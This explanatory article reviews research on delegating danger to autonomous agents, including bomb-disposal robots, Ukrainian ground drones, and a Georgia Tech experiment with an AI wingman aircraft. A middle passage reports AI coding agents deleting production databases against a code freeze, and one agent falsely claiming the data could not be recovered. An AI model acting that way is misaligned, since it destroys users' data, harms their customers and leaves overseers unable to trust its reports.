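# Delegating Risk to Autonomous Agents, and When It Becomes Over-Reliance

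## What it means to hand risk to an autonomous agent

Risk delegation means giving a dangerous part of a job to a machine so that the machine is in harm's way instead of a person. Armies have done this with remote-controlled robots for half a century. The same choice now arises with machines that decide their own actions, such as aircraft that fly beside a crewed fighter. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, ask how much danger people hand over, why they do it, and when it becomes over-reliance. Over-reliance means relying on the machine more than the stakes and the available evidence about it justify. It is hard to identify because someone who has weighed the matter and someone who has stopped paying attention may give the machine the same order.

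Bomb disposal is the familiar example. Lieutenant Colonel Andy Stevens of the UK Defence Academy told the defense news service Shephard (2011) that the principle is to "always put a robot into harm's way". The Wheelbarrow, a remote-controlled vehicle, was among the first robots British forces used in Northern Ireland, in 1972 (Shephard, 2011). The British Army believes it has saved hundreds of civilian and military lives, though the Army's *Explosive Ordnance Disposal (EOD)* page gives no count. A smaller robot called Dragon Runner can dig around a suspicious object with a mechanical arm and place a small charge to disrupt it, while its camera sends pictures to an operator at a safe distance.

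Ukraine's army now sends ground robots into danger thousands of times a week. They completed 31,398 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January, based on Defense Ministry data reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). Most were supply runs. Small attack drones have made the ground near the front nearly impassable for ordinary vehicles, and the robots carry loads of 200 to 300 kilograms under fire, according to *Machines instead of people* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026).

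The October total counts only successful missions, which the army logs and rewards with points that units use to buy equipment. It leaves out failed trips and doesn't show how many robots were lost or how many of the trips a soldier would otherwise have made. Some surely replaced a person. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 7,000 missions in January*, the defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, describes robots evacuating the wounded from places where sending people would add to the danger. Other trips may be ones that nobody would have attempted without a robot.

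### Operators, agents and levels of control

The operator is the person who works with such a machine and can direct it. Examples in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) include a screener whose tool flags dangerous bags, a pilot supervising an autopilot, a driver in a partly automated car and someone in charge of several unmanned vehicles at once.

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step instructions. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies, uses "agent" for systems that can perceive their surroundings, reason and act. An agent does not have to learn. In the Georgia Tech experiment described in *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), the agent flew a simulated aircraft by fixed rules and by default headed for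 the nearest suitable target.

By this standard the Wheelbarrow is not an agent, since a person steers it. People also still direct Ukraine's ground robots. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says it needs trained operators, and the mission figures do not show how much any of the robots decides alone. The XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, comes closer to being an agent. Hodges's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* describes a US exercise in which the pilots of two fighters each controlled two of these semi-autonomous aircraft. The Air Force wants them to reduce the risk to its aircrews while people keep strategic and ethical oversight.

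A person's control over an agent can range from steering every movement to giving no orders at all. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) divides this range into four levels: the person works alone; the person leads and the AI helps; the AI leads and asks the person for suggestions or confirmation; or the AI does everything once it has the task. Lubars and Tan surveyed people in the United States about 100 tasks, with about ten responses per task, and the average response did not favor full automation for any of them. Few people had worked with a capable agent in 2019, and the questions concerned imagined tasks, so the result probably reflects attitudes at the time more than what people do when they have an agent available.

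Bowers and colleagues let participants switch between three modes during a single mission. In the automatic mode, the agent set its own priorities. In the middle mode, the participant chose what the agent should look for and in which part of the map, and the agent worked out how to fly. In the override mode, the participant sent the agent to a specific point or told it to hold still.

A system can be highly automated and still give people a great deal of control, as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues. An elevator, for example, moves automatically, but the passenger chooses where it stops. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) takes up Shneiderman's view when it separates the division of work from the degree of automation and the degree of control.

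A person may also have less control in practice than on paper. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the idea of a span of control from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can handle. They ask how many agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. A fighter pilot who commands two Valkyries also has to fly their own aircraft, and may have little attention to spare for what either Valkyrie is doing.

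### Trust, reliance and compliance

In everyday speech, people who let a machine do something "trust" it, but researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from at least two kinds of behavior. Trust is the attitude that the agent will help achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Kohn and colleagues, who take this definition from Lee and See (2004), stress both conditions. If the outcome is certain, or if nobody stands to lose anything, trust is not needed.

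Reliance means letting the agent act without stepping in, and compliance means following its recommendation or alert. The bag screener is complying when opening a bag because the tool flagged it, and relying when waving the next bag through because the tool didn't flag it. Either behavior can go wrong without the other. Someone who has seen too many false alarms may stop complying with alerts but still rely on the tool when it gives none, so a single score for "use of the system" would not show which behavior had changed.

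To explain how the attitude leads to the behavior, Kohn and colleagues organize their review around a theoretical model that Mayer and colleagues published in 1995 for trust within organizations. In this model, a person first judges the other party's ability, principles and good intentions, and their general readiness to trust influences that judgment. They then weigh the resulting trust against the danger they see in the situation. If trust outweighs the danger, they act on it and make themselves vulnerable. The outcome then affects how they judge the other party next time. Good intentions and principles are hard to attribute to a machine, so Lee and See replaced the three qualities with the machine's performance, the process by which it works and the purpose its designers had.

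In this model, trust is only one of several factors that determine what a person does, so someone's behavior may not match their trust in the agent. A busy operator may let the agent continue because they have no time to take over. One measure in the review pairs a question about trust in the machine with one about confidence in one's own ability, on the theory that people rely on the machine when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. A pilot who has little trust in the autopilot may therefore leave it on if they have even less confidence in their own flying.

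### Task, exposure, authority and accountability

Risk delegation is having an agent do a hazardous subtask, which is a part of a task during which whoever does it may be harmed or destroyed. This moves exposure from the operator to the agent, meaning that the agent, rather than the operator, suffers the harm if something goes wrong. An operator who gives the agent every hazardous subtask practices full delegation. Asking an agent to draft a letter is not risk delegation, because the agent takes on work but no danger.

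Other writers on delegation are less concerned with danger. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind define delegation as a series of decisions that allocate a task and also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries and some way of establishing trust. They leave out who gets hurt, but the definition suits their subject, which is software agents passing work to one another and to people.

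Delegation can transfer the task, the exposure to risk, the authority to decide and the accountability afterwards, each separately from the others. This already happens between people. For example, a foreman who sends a roofer up a ladder hands over the task, the danger of falling and some of the authority over how to do the job, but keeps most of the accountability for an accident.

People often confuse authority with accountability. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, treats them as separate relations. Ownership ties an agent to the human responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act. In the paper's example, a user named Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 during a set period. The right expires when the period ends, or earlier if Alice revokes it, but she remains the accountable owner throughout.

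Noticing a problem is also different from having the authority to act on it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* describes a critic who can identify a fault in a piece of work but cannot stop the work. An operator who watches an agent closely but cannot halt it is in the same position.

Wang and colleagues hold that humans must make the final decision in high-stakes fields such as medicine and aviation, partly for accountability. An agent cannot pay damages with its own money or lose its license. It can still be unclear which of the people involved is accountable, and some of them may prefer that. Lubars and Tan mention that people may see delegation as a way to share blame.

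### Hard cases

A bomb-disposal robot such as the Wheelbarrow faces the danger in the technician's place, but the technician still decides, from a safe distance, whether to cut, lift or detonate. It is less clear whether the robot takes over the task, since a person working a remote-controlled arm is still doing much of the job. Because the Wheelbarrow makes no choices of its own, it falls just outside the strict definition. A robot that chose its own route to the device and its own method would meet it.

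Handing the risk to a robot also changes the kind of harm at stake. If the bomb goes off, the army loses a robot and bears part of the harm as a financial cost. This is a good trade because a robot is much easier to replace than a technician.

A driver who switches on automated steering and speed control hands over much of the driving but is still in the car if it leaves the road. The crew of an aircraft on autopilot is in the same position. This may be risky, but it is not risk delegation, because these people hand over the task while remaining exposed to the harm. The driver normally keeps the authority to take back the wheel, but that authority is of little use unless the driver monitors the system closely enough to notice a failure. People who monitor less than the job requires, a problem known in the field as complacency, may notice a failure too late.

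Lubars and Tan cite a finding by Perkins and colleagues that people rely on automation less as the probability of death goes up, and Kohn and colleagues likewise report that users become more self-reliant when risk is high. Yet bomb-disposal teams send in a robot because the probability of death is high. The difference probably depends on whether delegating removes the person from danger. A frightened driver takes the wheel because they will be in the car if it crashes, whereas a technician who sends a robot will not be in the blast. Studies of how "risk" affects the use of automation can therefore reach opposite conclusions unless they specify whose risk they mean.

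Software agents can also act against their instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. During a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the application's live production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. According to SaaStr, the instructions to the agent had included eleven warnings in capital letters.

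SaaStr bore the damage that the Replit agent caused, though the loss was smaller than it first looked. The agent had falsely reported that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin got the data back by hand, according to Fortune (2025). He later told the magazine that he should have challenged the report instead of relying on it. The agent had no customers or records of its own to lose. Giving an agent access to valuable data does not transfer the risk of losing that data to the agent, because the agent cannot bear any of the loss.

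The agent's authority is the least clear part of this case. Lemkin had told the agent that it no longer had permission to change anything, but it still had working access to the live data. The platform used one database for both testing and real use, which SaaStr admits it had never thought of. Only a technical block on the agent's access would have protected the data. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) discusses the incident and treats permissions and separate environments as the first line of defense, with human supervision to deal with the remaining risks. Tomašev and colleagues give deleting a database as an example of an irreversible act, and they want stricter limits on authority and liability for such acts than for, say, drafting an email.

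People at SaaStr and Replit ended up accountable for the deletion. SaaStr took some blame for the setup. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The agent's output included an apology, which Fortune quoted, but the agent bears no consequences, and its apology does nothing for whoever lost the data.

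Delegating risk to an agent can also harm people who had no part in the decision. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage, significant data loss and harm to customers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that some of those customers could not do business during the outage and that the data was eventually recovered. The rental businesses had not chosen the agent, and many may not have known it existed.

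Physical machines can also shift danger from the operator to a bystander. A car under automated control can hit a pedestrian, and a robot that sets off a bomb by mistake can injure a passerby while its operator stays safe. These cases fall outside the definition because the agent has not taken on the danger. But the operator is safer whether the danger passes to the agent or to a bystander, and may not notice the difference.

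### Measuring what people hand over

Experimenters can measure risk delegation from people's behavior. In the Georgia Tech game, identifying a hostile weapon was the hazardous subtask because it meant flying into the weapon's range. Both the participant's aircraft and the agent's could do it. Bowers and colleagues recorded the percentage of the team's weapon identifications that the agent made. They read a high percentage as a sign that the participant tolerated more risk to the agent than to themselves.

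The percentage leaves out weapons that neither the participant nor the agent identified. If a map holds ten weapons, a participant who identifies none of them scores 100 percent whether the agent identifies four or all ten. When the agent identifies only four, the participant has delegated some of the danger, but six weapons remain unidentified.

Commands come closer to showing what participants intended. The researchers logged how long the agent spent in each mode and whether participants told it to look for weapons or only for the safer targets. The absence of a command is hard to interpret, because in automatic mode a formula determined whether the agent went after weapons, based on its remaining health and the number of hostile targets nearby. A participant who never gave an order could still have handed the agent dangerous work by default.

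Damage to each aircraft is the closest measure of actual harm. Both aircraft started with ten health points and lost points while within a weapon's range. But damage depends on skill and luck as well as on who took the dangerous jobs. The designers also made the agent's aircraft sturdier, so it lost fewer points than the other aircraft would in the same time under fire. Counting lost points would therefore understate how much danger the agent had taken over.

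Bowers and colleagues measured trust separately from these figures. After the last round, they gave participants a questionnaire they had written themselves about the agent's competence and reliability. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most often measure trust in automation with such home-made scales, and warn that this makes results hard to compare between studies.

People can delegate a dangerous task to an agent without trusting its ability, so their behavior can't always replace a questionnaire as a measure of trust. Kohn and colleagues call delegation a strong indication of trust because it requires a person to trust the automation more than their own ability to do the task. That is reasonable for a driver or a pilot, who stays exposed to the machine's mistakes, but not when delegating the task also removes the person from danger. In the Georgia Tech game, the agent's aircraft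 withstood fire better than the participant's, and the team lost 300 points if it was destroyed, compared with 400 for the participant's. A participant who thought the agent was a poor pilot still had good reason to send it in first, much as a bomb technician can send in a robot without expecting it to come back.

A participant may also think highly of the agent but keep some of the dangerous work, to finish sooner or because they enjoy the flying. Another may hand it all over only because they have too much else to do. People with quite different reasons could produce similar logs. Bowers and colleagues also interviewed participants afterwards about their strategies.

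## An experiment on sharing danger with an AI aircraft

The Georgia Tech experiment tested whether people who know more about an agent give it more of the danger. Bowers and colleagues published it in May 2025 as a study of familiarization, which is anything an operator reads, hears or practices to learn about an agent before working with it. Earlier research had found that human teams tend to perform better when their members know each other's abilities and habits. People can also guess a good deal about a new colleague because the colleague is human, but they can't do this with a program. The researchers wanted to know which facts about an agent help an operator most, and whether people learn them better from reading or from practice.

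The researchers predicted that familiarization would raise scores, lead people to send the agent after weapons more often, give them a more accurate idea of how it behaved, and reduce their workload. The results supported only the prediction about weapons.

### The game

The participant and the agent each flew one aircraft over a map of unknown targets. The participant steered by clicking on the map and sent commands to the agent from a panel of buttons. The team had four minutes to classify each target as neutral or hostile and identify the weapon at each hostile one.

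Both aircraft carried a long-range sensor that could identify targets from outside any weapon's range, and a short-range sensor that could identify weapons only from within their range. The designers made the agent's aircraft sturdier because a real uncrewed aircraft would probably differ in build from a crewed one. The difference in sturdiness gave participants a reason to look for targets themselves and leave the search for weapons to the agent.

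The team's score for a round came from six items:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each target identified | +10 |
| Each weapon identified | +5 |
| Each health point left at the end | +70 |
| Each second left at the end | +15 |
| Agent's aircraft destroyed | −300 |
| Participant's aircraft destroyed | −400 |

The health bonus was at most 700 points, for the ten health points of the participant's own aircraft, so damage to the agent seems not to have lowered the score unless the agent was destroyed. The team earned the time bonus only if it identified every target and every weapon within the four minutes. The agent could not reach all the weapons in time by itself, so a participant who wanted the time bonus had to fly into danger too.

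Participants could switch at any moment between three modes. In Auto mode the agent set its own priorities, in Priorities mode the participant set them, and in Override mode the participant directed the agent's movements. Auto mode used two formulas. One determined whether the agent went after weapons, and the other sent it to the quarter of the map with the most unknown targets if that quarter had at least seven more than the quarter with the next most.

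### Three ways to prepare

The researchers recruited 60 students and faculty members, aged 18 to 39, from a local university. A quarter were women. Participants had to play video games for at least an hour a week, or have done so in the past, and 55 had played for more than five hours a week. All participants were paid, and the top 20% got a 25% bonus.

The researchers split the participants into three groups of 20, using a questionnaire to balance the groups for age, gender, gaming, experience with AI and general readiness to trust technology. The document group read six pages about how the agent planned its path and made decisions, what it was good and bad at, and some technical details. The researchers based these pages on model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a machine-learning model. The practice group instead flew a training round with the agent, in which they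 could try out commands with nothing at stake. The control group learned only that the agent would help with the search and how to command it.

The document and control groups also flew a training round, but without the agent, so all three groups began with some practice at the game but differed in what they knew about the agent.

Everyone then flew the same four maps. The researchers paused each round three times to ask where the two aircraft were and how much health each had left. These questions measured situation awareness, which is knowing what is around you, what it means and what will happen next. After the fourth round, participants rated their workload and their trust in the agent, took a short quiz about its behavior and did an interview.

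### Who did the dangerous work

Participants in the document and practice groups more often ordered the agent to identify weapons than the control group did (p=0.021). If familiarization made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The two groups also less often told the agent to look only for targets (p=0.0007).

An agent sent to identify a weapon may arrive late or find that the participant has already identified it, so orders do not always lead to identifications. The agent made a larger share of the weapon identifications in the document group than in the other groups. This difference was statistically significant in the first two rounds (p=0.0199) but not over all four (p=0.115). After the first two rounds, the control group also began to send the agent after weapons, and the three groups' strategies grew more alike. Bowers and colleagues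 conclude that familiarization helped people discover the strategy sooner. The advantage was brief, since the first two rounds total eight minutes of play.

Some of these results could be flukes. The paper gives p-values for fifteen comparisons and applies the usual threshold of 0.05 to each. If there were no real effects, fifteen independent tests would have a slightly better than even chance of producing at least one "significant" result. A strict correction would divide the threshold by fifteen, to about 0.003, and only the difference in target-only orders would pass. That correction is harsh when the tests overlap as much as these do. The result that passes also concerns the same behavior as the weapon orders, so the basic finding that familiarized people gave the agent more dangerous orders is probably sound, but the smaller differences between groups deserve less confidence.

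Many people in the document group went further and practiced full delegation, identifying targets and leaving every weapon to the agent. The paper doesn't give their number, but it reports that most participants who played this way were in the document group.

The interviews suggest why. Thirteen participants, nine of them from the document group, said it had helped to know the agent's strengths and weaknesses, especially that it could avoid weapon damage. They used this to give the agent the weapons and then guided it along a more efficient route. More participants (23) valued knowing how the agent made decisions, because they could then predict where it would go. Only seven of them had read the document, and the rest had worked out what they knew by watching.

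### How closely people controlled the agent

All three groups kept the agent in Priorities mode more than 70% of the time. The document group used Override mode more than the others (p=0.031) and Auto mode less (p=0.025). These participants gave the agent more of the danger but kept more control over where it flew. They would have seemed the most reluctant to delegate to someone who looked only at how much freedom the agent had.

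A few minutes of trying Auto mode evidently reassured people more than six pages of explanation. The practice group used the mode more, especially in the first two rounds (p=0.014), and then cut back (p=0.05). In interviews, eight of its members said the mode worked well, compared with two people in the other groups. Six participants from the document and control groups said they had hesitated to use Auto because they did not understand it and would not risk experimenting once the rounds counted.

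Individuals varied far more than these averages suggest. Seven participants micromanaged the agent, sending it from point to point so constantly that they neglected their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed, and some took heavy damage or failed the round. Other participants sent no commands in any of the four rounds, so the agent presumably followed its own formulas throughout. The researchers do not know why the seven micromanaged and suggest that future work look at personality.

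The level of control had no significant effect on the team's score overall. This seems inconsistent with the micromanagers' poor results, but seven people may be too few to change the result for sixty. It is also possible that the micromanagers did badly because they stopped watching their own aircraft, and that someone who gave frequent orders while still watching it would have done fine.

How the two aircraft divided the map seems to have mattered more. Most participants searched one half and sent the agent to search the other, and some of them scored high and some low. A few kept the two aircraft close together for most of the round and tended to score low.

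### Scores, understanding and effort

Familiarization did not raise scores. The group averages were within 20 points of one another, the amount a team earned for identifying two targets.

| Group | Average score | Standard deviation | Quiz score (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 1287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice | 1295 | 253 | 1.84 |
| Control | 1275 | 236 | 1.50 |

Bowers and colleagues conclude that this refutes their prediction, which is a little too strong. With 20 people per group and this much variation, the margin of error on the difference between the document and control groups could be as much as 120 points in either direction, so the experiment rules out a very large benefit but not a moderate one.

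The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. The document group's scores look much less spread out than the other groups', but this difference was not significant either (p=0.184).

The quiz described three situations and asked what the agent would do. The two familiarized groups did slightly better than the control group, but again the difference could easily be due to chance (p=0.37). At least one of the questions offered only two answers. If all three did, guessing would give an average score of 1.5, the same as the control group's.

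The third and hardest question was whether the agent would favor a quarter of the map with six more targets than the others. The answer was no, because the formula required seven. Fewer than half of each group got it right, including the people who had read about the agent's decision-making. Most participants said in interviews that the two formulas were too complicated to be useful during play. On the question about the agent's route, which people can see, the practice group did best, with about 90% correct.

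Prior knowledge of AI did not help much. In the two familiarized groups, participants with experience in AI or machine learning averaged 1.45 on the quiz, compared with 2.11 for those without it. In the control group, the experienced participants did better, averaging 1.69 compared with 1.14. The researchers suspect that the experienced participants relied on their existing beliefs about rule-based programs, which did not always apply to this one.

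The group that practiced with the agent reported significantly more effort (p=0.016) and frustration (p=0.027) than the other two groups, while situation awareness was about the same in all three. Across the experiment, people were more frustrated when they identified more of the weapons than the agent did, when they finished early and when the aircraft took more damage. Leaving the dangerous work to the agent may therefore have made the game more pleasant as well as safer, although a correlation can't establish that.

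### Was the document group too cautious?

Bowers and colleagues argue that the document led to "over-fixation" on giving the agent all the weapons, and that this kept many participants from higher scores. Participants who delegated everything typically scored around 1,300 points, with 600 for identifying all the targets and a 700-point bonus for an undamaged aircraft. They could not earn the time bonus, which gave the fastest team 1,260 points for finishing 84 seconds early. The best players took on some of the weapons and earned both bonuses.

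For most people, however, 1300 was a good score. It was slightly above the average of every group, including the practice group, whose members were supposedly freer to experiment. The researchers report that many participants who tried to finish early lost more points from damage than they gained from speed, so a player of ordinary skill who copied the best players might well have scored lower.

The document group also improved more steadily than the others and scored highest in the final round. This suggests that the document did not trap people in a poor strategy, because they should then have fallen behind as the other groups gained experience.

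The paper gives no evidence that the full delegators could have scored higher by sharing the danger, which the researchers would need to show over-fixation. The people who earned both bonuses may simply have been better at the game, so their success is little evidence of what the others should have done. A better test would have the same people fly some rounds with instructions to identify a few weapons themselves, and compare their scores with and without the instructions.

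Only the top 20% received the bonus, so a dependable score near the average was probably not enough to win it, and participants who wanted it had a reason to take risks. Some of the full delegators may therefore have been too cautious. But that would be a mistake about how to win the bonus, and it would not show that they relied too much on the agent.

The paper's abstract describes the document group as biased toward "risk-averse" behavior, while its discussion says that familiarization made participants more tolerant of risk to the agent. Both descriptions fit the same orders, because a participant who sends the agent into fire to protect their own aircraft is avoiding risk to one aircraft by accepting it for the other. The designers made the agent's aircraft sturdier, and they say that the game has no obvious best strategy. Participants who read the document learned about the agent's advantage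 and used it.

The claim is more convincing about experimentation. The document group tried Auto mode least, and may have missed ways of playing that would have suited them. One possible reason they tried it least is that people tend to give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they experience it, which psychologists call the description-experience gap. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern among users of AI agents, based on 365 ratings of possible failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it less severe than people who only thought it plausible, and were more willing to delegate again.

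This could explain why people who had only read about Auto mode avoided it. It explains less about the weapons, because all three groups heard the same briefing on the game and flew a training round first. The users in *Babysitting AI Agents* also had not been assigned to experience failures, so those who had experienced one and still used agents may have minded failures less to begin with.

### Simulated danger and an agent that worked

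Nobody in the experiment could get hurt, and the penalties for losing the two aircraft were only 100 points apart. In a real mission, one loss could be a death and the other an expensive piece of equipment. The game can't show whether real crews would therefore hand over even more of the danger than the document group did, or would need the weapons identified badly enough to go in themselves.

The participants were also mostly young people who played a lot of video games, so they were probably quick to learn the controls and used to losing aircraft on a screen. Bowers and colleagues hope to inform training for high-stakes operations, but the operators there would be professionals with months or years of preparation. A group difference that fades after eight minutes of play may not matter much for those professionals.

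A more serious gap is that the agent worked as designed, and the researchers did not make it malfunction to see who would notice. The experiment measured risk delegation, but the agent's share of the weapon identifications can't show whether participants were still monitoring it. An earlier simulator study from the same laboratory, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues' *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, did include unplanned failures, and some participants took damage because they did not step in.

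The situation awareness questions come closest to filling this gap, since they covered the agent's position and health. But the paper compares the answers only across the three groups. It does not report whether full delegators knew less about the agent's condition than people who shared the danger, which would help show whether the delegators were still paying attention.

The paper also does not report the groups' trust scores, so it is unclear whether the full delegators thought well of the agent's flying. The trust questionnaire had between 17 and 23 questions, and the answers were highly consistent with one another.

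### The researchers' advice on familiarization

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and free exploration. The document would help operators quickly see how to divide the work, and practice would let them try unfamiliar modes while mistakes are still harmless. The recommendation is sensible, but no group in the experiment received the combination. People who have read the document might use their practice time only to confirm what they read.

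The results also suggest that the document could be much shorter. Participants used the facts that the agent withstood fire well and headed for the nearest suitable target, but most did not need the formulas. Eight members of the document group said they needed one or two rounds before they could apply what they had read. A single page might have worked just as well, perhaps with an optional technical appendix for the participants with AI experience, who wanted more detail.

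Other research gives some support to the structured part of the advice. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of learning a new logistics task with an AI partner. Some participants got early guidance on how to use the AI's help, and others learned at their own pace. The guided participants worked with the AI more robustly and tended to score higher. The AI's help made the most difference in the highest-stakes periods of the game, so it mattered when people used it. This suggests that operators may not learn the most useful lesson through free exploration alone, although Lange and colleagues did not test a written document.

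Giving people facts about a machine does not necessarily improve how they use it. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants searched images for mines with the help of an automated detector. Some knew how many false alarms to expect, but this did not significantly improve their ability to find the mines. Similarly, the Georgia Tech document changed how people played but did not raise their average score.

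Information about what an agent is doing and why may be more useful to operators than a general description. In a later surveillance experiment with several agents, summarized in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor* (2025), greater transparency improved performance and made the teams work together more fluently. Agbeyibor, who also worked on the 2025 game, argues that people need to understand an agent's plans, reasoning, predicted outcomes and uncertainties. Operators can learn how an agent usually chooses a target from a pre-mission document, but they need live information to know when it is down to its last health point.

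Bowers and colleagues also want training to correct false beliefs about AI. Some participants without a technical background assumed that every machine-learning system keeps learning as it operates. The rules of the game's agent never changed, but someone who thought it was learning might have let it repeat a mistake in the hope that it would improve.

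## How rewarding both safety and speed shapes the choice

The aircraft game rewarded participants for keeping their own aircraft undamaged and for finishing early, and they often had to give up some of one to get the other. Each health point kept was worth 70 points and each second saved was worth 15, so one health point was worth about 4.7 seconds. A participant who lost one health point to save five seconds gained five points overall, as long as the team completed the map.

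Each weapon earned only 5 points, so a participant had to identify fourteen to make up for one lost health point. The main incentive to approach a weapon was the time bonus, which participants could not earn if they left all the weapons to the agent.

The score also made the participant's aircraft much more valuable than the agent's. Losing the agent's aircraft carried a 300-point penalty. Participants who lost their own aircraft were penalized 400 points and also lost their health bonus, which left them 1,100 points below an undamaged finish. Even if the two aircraft had been equally sturdy, sending the agent toward the weapons would have risked fewer points.

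### The gamble on finishing early

Participants who delegated fully typically earned about 1,300 points. Suppose a participant helps with the weapons instead, loses four health points and finishes with 30 seconds left. They gain 450 points from the time bonus and lose 280 for the damage, for a net gain of 170. If they lose six health points and finish with only 15 seconds left, they gain 225 points and lose 420, which leaves them 195 points worse off than if they had delegated fully.

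Finishing is uncertain, and the damage comes first. A team that runs out of time loses the health points and gets no bonus. If the participant loses four health points either way, the attempt raises the average score only when the chance of finishing exceeds 280/450, or about 62%. More generally, the chance has to exceed

(70 × health points lost) / (15 × seconds left at the finish).

For the six-point example the formula gives 187%, which means that the attempt loses points even when it succeeds.

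This simplification leaves out the 5 points for each extra weapon, which would lower the required chance slightly, and the possibility of losing the aircraft, which would raise it. Participants who realized after three minutes that the team would not finish could also pull back and keep their remaining health, so the gamble put less at risk for players who knew when to give up.

A team's skill strongly affected how much lost health its time bonus could offset. The fastest team's bonus would have offset nine lost health points with 630 points of score left over. A team that finished with ten seconds left earned only enough to offset two. Under the same scoring system, a fast player could therefore have good reason to share the danger, and a slower one to leave it all to the agent.

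### A prize for the top fifth

Full delegation produced a steady, average score. This score would suit a commander who wanted dependable missions, but it was probably too low to win the bonus for the top 20% of participants.

The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the winning score. If the scores of all three groups together followed a bell curve, the top fifth of single rounds would start at about 1,465 points, 165 more than a typical full delegator earned. Nobody has published the actual cut-off. Bowers and colleagues do not specify whether they ranked people by best round, total or average, and the guide to the game's public code (gt-cec's *MAISR*) covers the settings but not the payments.

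The ranking method matters because good and bad rounds partly cancel out in an average. If each participant's four rounds were independent, the cut-off for a four-round average would be only about 1,375. Some people are consistently better than others, so the true cut-off for averages probably lies between the two estimates. A participant who scored 1,300 in every round would have missed the bonus in either case.

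Suppose the researchers ranked single rounds, and a participant has a 20% chance of succeeding at the four-point, 30-second attempt. Success would bring the score to 1,470, just above the estimated cut-off for the prize, and failure would leave it at 1,020. The attempt lowers the participant's average score by 190 points, but it raises their chance of the prize from almost nothing to about 20%. A participant who cares only about the prize should therefore make the attempt, even though it would raise their average score only if their chance of success were above 62%.

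A ranking by average would weaken this incentive, because one successful gamble adds only about 42 points to a four-round average, so a participant would have to succeed repeatedly. Participants also may not have known about the bonus before they played, or cared much about it. The bonus gave them a reason to take chances, but the published results can't show whether anyone acted on it.

### When protection costs time

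The same conflict is easier to analyze in a search task from the University of Michigan, because the person makes one yes-or-no choice at each step. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with this task, involving 54 students in total. Each student guided a simulated soldier through 40 sites in a town where gunmen might be hiding. A drone scanned each site and reported the probability of a threat. The student then chose whether to send in an armored robot for protection or let the soldier enter alone.

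The robot took about 15 seconds to deploy. A soldier who met a gunman lost five health points without the robot and none with it. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), from the same team, reports that students had 25 minutes for the whole mission. Sending the robot to all 40 sites would have taken 10 of those minutes. In the second experiment, 23 of the sites contained a threat.

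The researchers represent a person's priorities with two weights that add up to one, a weight on health and a weight on time. Going in alone has an expected cost equal to the threat probability times the health weight times the health lost in an attack. Sending the robot has a certain cost, the time weight times the cost of the delay. The robot is the better choice when the first cost is larger than the second, or when

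threat probability > (time weight × time cost) / (health weight × health loss).

Suppose the delay carries a penalty of 1.5 units and an injury a penalty of 5. A person who gives health and time equal weight should send the robot whenever the threat probability is above 30%. With a health weight of 0.8, the threshold falls to 7.5%. With a health weight of 0.2, the threshold is 120%, so this person should never send the robot, even when the drone reports a threat probability of 100%.

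The thresholds also depend on the penalties, which someone has to choose. Bhat and colleagues gave delay and injury an equal penalty of 10 in their computer simulations, and the same penalties then lead to different decisions.

| Weight on health | Threshold if delay costs 1.5 and injury 5 | Threshold if both cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never send the robot | Never send the robot |
| 0.5 | 30% | 100% |
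| 0.8 | 7.5% | 25% |

A person with a low threshold may calculate that the robot should go to every site. Their choices would then look the same as those of someone who never reads the drone's report. To tell the two apart, a study could include some sites that are almost certainly safe and see whether the person lets the soldier go in alone.

The formula leaves out gunfire damage to the robot. If each threat also damaged the robot, that damage would reduce the benefit of sending it and raise the threshold. The formula also gives a soldier's last five health points the same weight as the first five, although few people would value them equally.

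A low threshold can look like a mistake even when it is right. At a threat probability of 7.5%, the robot would find nobody on about twelve of every thirteen trips, so someone who judges each decision by its result will mostly see wasted delays. The simulated people in Bhat and colleagues' study judged the robot's advice this way. When both the person and the robot were extremely cautious, trust in the robot was generally low, even though they had the same priorities.

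### An adviser that learns a person's priorities

At each site, a program also recommended whether the students should use the armored robot, and they rated their trust in the recommendations after leaving. The scores therefore measure trust in the program, not in the robot that faced the gunmen. Following the advice could expose students to more danger if the program recommended going in without the robot.

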